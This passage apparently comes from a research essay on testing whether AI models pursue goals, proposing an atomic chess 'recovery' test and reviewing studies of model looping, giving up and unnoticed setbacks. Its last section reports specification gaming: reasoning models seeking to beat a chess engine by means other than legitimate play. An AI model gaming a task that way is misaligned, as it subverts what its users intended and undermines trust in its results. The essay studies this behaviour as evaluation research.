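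Average height is an imperfect measure of willingness to rebuild, because a model that quits after its tower falls at 11 blocks scores higher than one that quits after a fall at five. The program also gave the model the option to stop and a reason to do so. Rebuilding requires only persistence, not plasticity, since the model can repeat the commands it used the first time. A model that stacked blocks out of habit would also rebuild the tower. A better test would make the original approach useless, so that the player has to find a new one.

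### A recovery test in atomic chess

Here is how such a test could work. White is to move in this position:

- **White:** king g1, queen d1, pawns f2, g2 and h3
- **Black:** king g8, rook e8, pawns a7, f7, g7 and h7

1. The tester lets the player form a plan. Suppose the player, as White, moves the queen to c2. It now threatens to take the pawn on h7, which would explode the black king. The tester uses only games in which the player chooses this move itself.
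2. Black blocks the plan by advancing the pawn from g7 to g6, where it stands between the queen and h7.
3. The tester asks the player to choose between two queen moves. From c4, the queen threatens the pawn on f7, which is also next to the king. From a4, it threatens the rook on e8, but that explosion would not reach the king.
4. The tester compares the choice with one in a control position, in which Black has moved the a-pawn instead and the way to h7 is still open. The player can now take on h7 or make either of the other two moves.

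The two moves in the third step should be about equally easy to find. In each, the queen moves two squares and attacks something at the far end of a diagonal. The tester can check this by asking the player beforehand what the queen could capture from each square and what each explosion would remove. Under ordinary rules, the move to a4 is more attractive because nothing defends the rook, while the king could recapture if the queen took on f7.

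The control position shows whether the player planned to take on h7. It might have moved its queen to c2 only because the move is common in ordinary chess. If it doesn't take on h7 when it can, its choice after the setback is not a recovery. The control also shows whether the player tends to move its queen to c4 even without a setback. A player choosing at random would move there a third of the time in the control and half the time after the setback, so the tester should look for a larger increase than that.

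A second control keeps the setback and adds a black pawn on e6, which blocks the diagonal from c4 to f7. The move to c4 looks much the same as before but no longer threatens the king.

| Explanation of the capability drop | Control, plan still open | Plan blocked, f7 open | Plan blocked, f7 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to win, with enough skill for these positions | Takes on h7 | Moves to c4 | No strong preference |
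| Trying to win, with too little skill | Sometimes takes on h7 | Either move | Either move |
| Pursuing the old objective | Probably moves to a4 | Probably moves to a4 | Probably moves to a4 |
| Recall | Probably moves to a4 | Probably moves to a4 | Probably moves to a4 |

A player in the first row could still lose most of its atomic chess games, since full games take much more skill than these positions. If a player seems to belong in the second row, the tester can make the positions easier and see whether the player starts to recover.

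These positions cannot show whether a player is pursuing the old objective or relying on recall, because winning a rook is both a familiar idea and a step toward checkmate. To distinguish the two, the tester needs a second set of positions in which Black blocks an unusual checkmate and another unusual checkmate becomes possible. A player pursuing the old objective should look for the second checkmate, which a player relying on recall would have no reason to prefer.

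A player could find one new route by luck, so the tester can block that one too. If Black answers the move to c4 by putting the rook on e6, the queen can go to c7 and threaten f7 along the row. A player that switches its target from h7 to f7, and then finds another way to reach f7, shows both persistence and plasticity. The tester would need many different positions. Some can be mirror images, like the mirrored grids of Arghal and colleagues, because swapping left and right doesn't change the difficulty of a chess position in which neither side can castle.

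### Repetition that looks like persistence

Everitt and colleagues counted how often language models measured a block and found that the models, especially the weaker ones, sometimes repeated the measurement over and over. They note that one cannot tell from the count whether the behaviour was habitual or deliberate.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as repeating an earlier command and getting exactly the same result, so that the step adds no information. By this definition, measuring a block again is not a loop if the reading changes. On a set of programming-style tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the system replaced older steps with a summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of the runs where it looped and 12% of the others, though harder tasks may cause both loops and failures.

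Some of this repetition comes from missing information. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a history with its latest command and the result either present or deleted. The model repeated the command 3.3% of the time when they were present and 48.8% of the time when they were deleted. A chess player whose notes no longer show that a plan failed may likewise try it again.

But information alone doesn't always help. The researchers also added a program that refused repeated commands and returned the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a command it had already used, about as often as without the program. Training against loops later reduced the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model at least, most of the repetition seems to have done little to help it reach its goal.

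*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model can get stuck even if it learned from examples that mostly made progress. Suppose that at some point in a problem, 70% of the examples take a useful step and 30% restate a known fact. If the model cannot tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it divides the 70% evenly among them, so each has a 14% probability, while restating the fact still has 30%. A model set to choose the most likely option will therefore restate the fact, and may do so repeatedly.

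In another reported case, a model reached a contradiction in a maths problem, then started over several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time. The model may have been trying to solve the problem, but the number of attempts is poor evidence of that, however persistent it made the model look.

Models loop more often when the task is hard. When the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B was set to always choose the most likely next token, it looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems in a maths contest and 13% of its answers to the easiest. A rule variant that is hard for a model may therefore produce more repetition that could be mistaken for persistence than the standard game does. Some of the extra text that GPT-5 wrote about strange boards may also have been repetition.

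Counting steps can make giving up look like persistence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that was still repeating that it was giving up on its 71st turn. Another agent often repeated a command three or more times just before it quit.

This problem affects the recovery test less because the old move no longer works. A looping player would try to take on h7 again, which is now illegal, or move its queen back and forth, and neither opens a new way to win.

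### Giving up when the game seems lost

A player that stops trying may have had a goal and decided it was out of reach. Strong chess players resign when they are a queen down against a good opponent, while beginners often play on until checkmate, so resigning in that situation is more a sign of skill than of indifference.

Some tests of human persistence have the same problem. Everitt and colleagues describe one in which people try to make words from sets of letters, some of which can't form a word. Longer attempts count as a sign of stronger motivation, but someone who correctly concludes that a puzzle is impossible has good reason to stop.

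The GPT-4 model that abandoned its tower had just read that the wind was making construction very difficult. Stopping was reasonable if it expected the next tower to fall too. A tester could check this explanation by telling the model that the wind had dropped. If it then started building again, its belief about the wind would explain the stopping better than a lack of interest in the tower.

For a recovery test in chess, the tester should use positions that are still winnable and ask the player to estimate its chances before it decides whether to continue. A player that resigns after estimating a 2% chance of winning may simply have misjudged the position, but it is harder to say that a player was trying to win if it resigned after estimating 80%. The tester can also remove the option to resign, as in the choice between two queen moves.

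### Setbacks the player does not notice

A player can't respond to a setback it hasn't noticed. In the experiment with the metal plate, the person could usually feel the heat only within about four units (roughly 2.5 cm each) of its source. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 at distances of one to four units, but only 0.15 at five to six. At the greater distance, the person wanted to find the heat source just as much but usually couldn't feel the heat.

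A language model may lose track of the board in a similar way. If it still represents Black's pawn as being on g7, taking on h7 is a sensible attempt to win. More than half of the wrong moves Arghal and colleagues studied made sense given the map they had decoded from the model. They gave their model a view of the whole grid partly because language models, including leading ones, often backtracked needlessly when shown only part of it. They could not easily tell whether this backtracking reflected a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

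The tester should show the full board after every move and ask the player where the important pieces are. If the player still tries to take on h7, the tester can point out that the pawn on g6 is in the way. If the player then moves its queen to c4, it had probably missed the block, but if it tries to take on h7 again, it is probably in a loop.

### Looking for a win outside the game

A player that cannot win by playing well may look for another way to win. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a chess engine that was far too strong for them. Two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, often tried to win by means other than playing chess. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

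These models played much worse than their opponent, but some of their actions make little sense unless aimed at the result. A tester who judged only the quality of their chess would have missed this evidence of a goal.

One objection is that the prompt encouraged the behaviour. It set winning as the task, rather than playing fairly, and described the opponent as powerful. Telling a model that normal play won't work comes close to suggesting that it try something else. This is a good reason not to conclude that the models would cheat if someone simply asked them for a game of chess. It matters less for whether they were pursuing a goal, because any such test has to give the player an aim, and these models changed their approach to suit that aim.

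Some of them may still have been repeating tricks that had earned rewards in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training models to reason substantially increases this kind of behaviour, but could not determine how much of it comes from exploits that the training had rewarded. A tester could block the shortcut and see what the model does next. If it looks for another shortcut, or goes back to trying to win on the board, a remembered trick no longer fully explains its behaviour.
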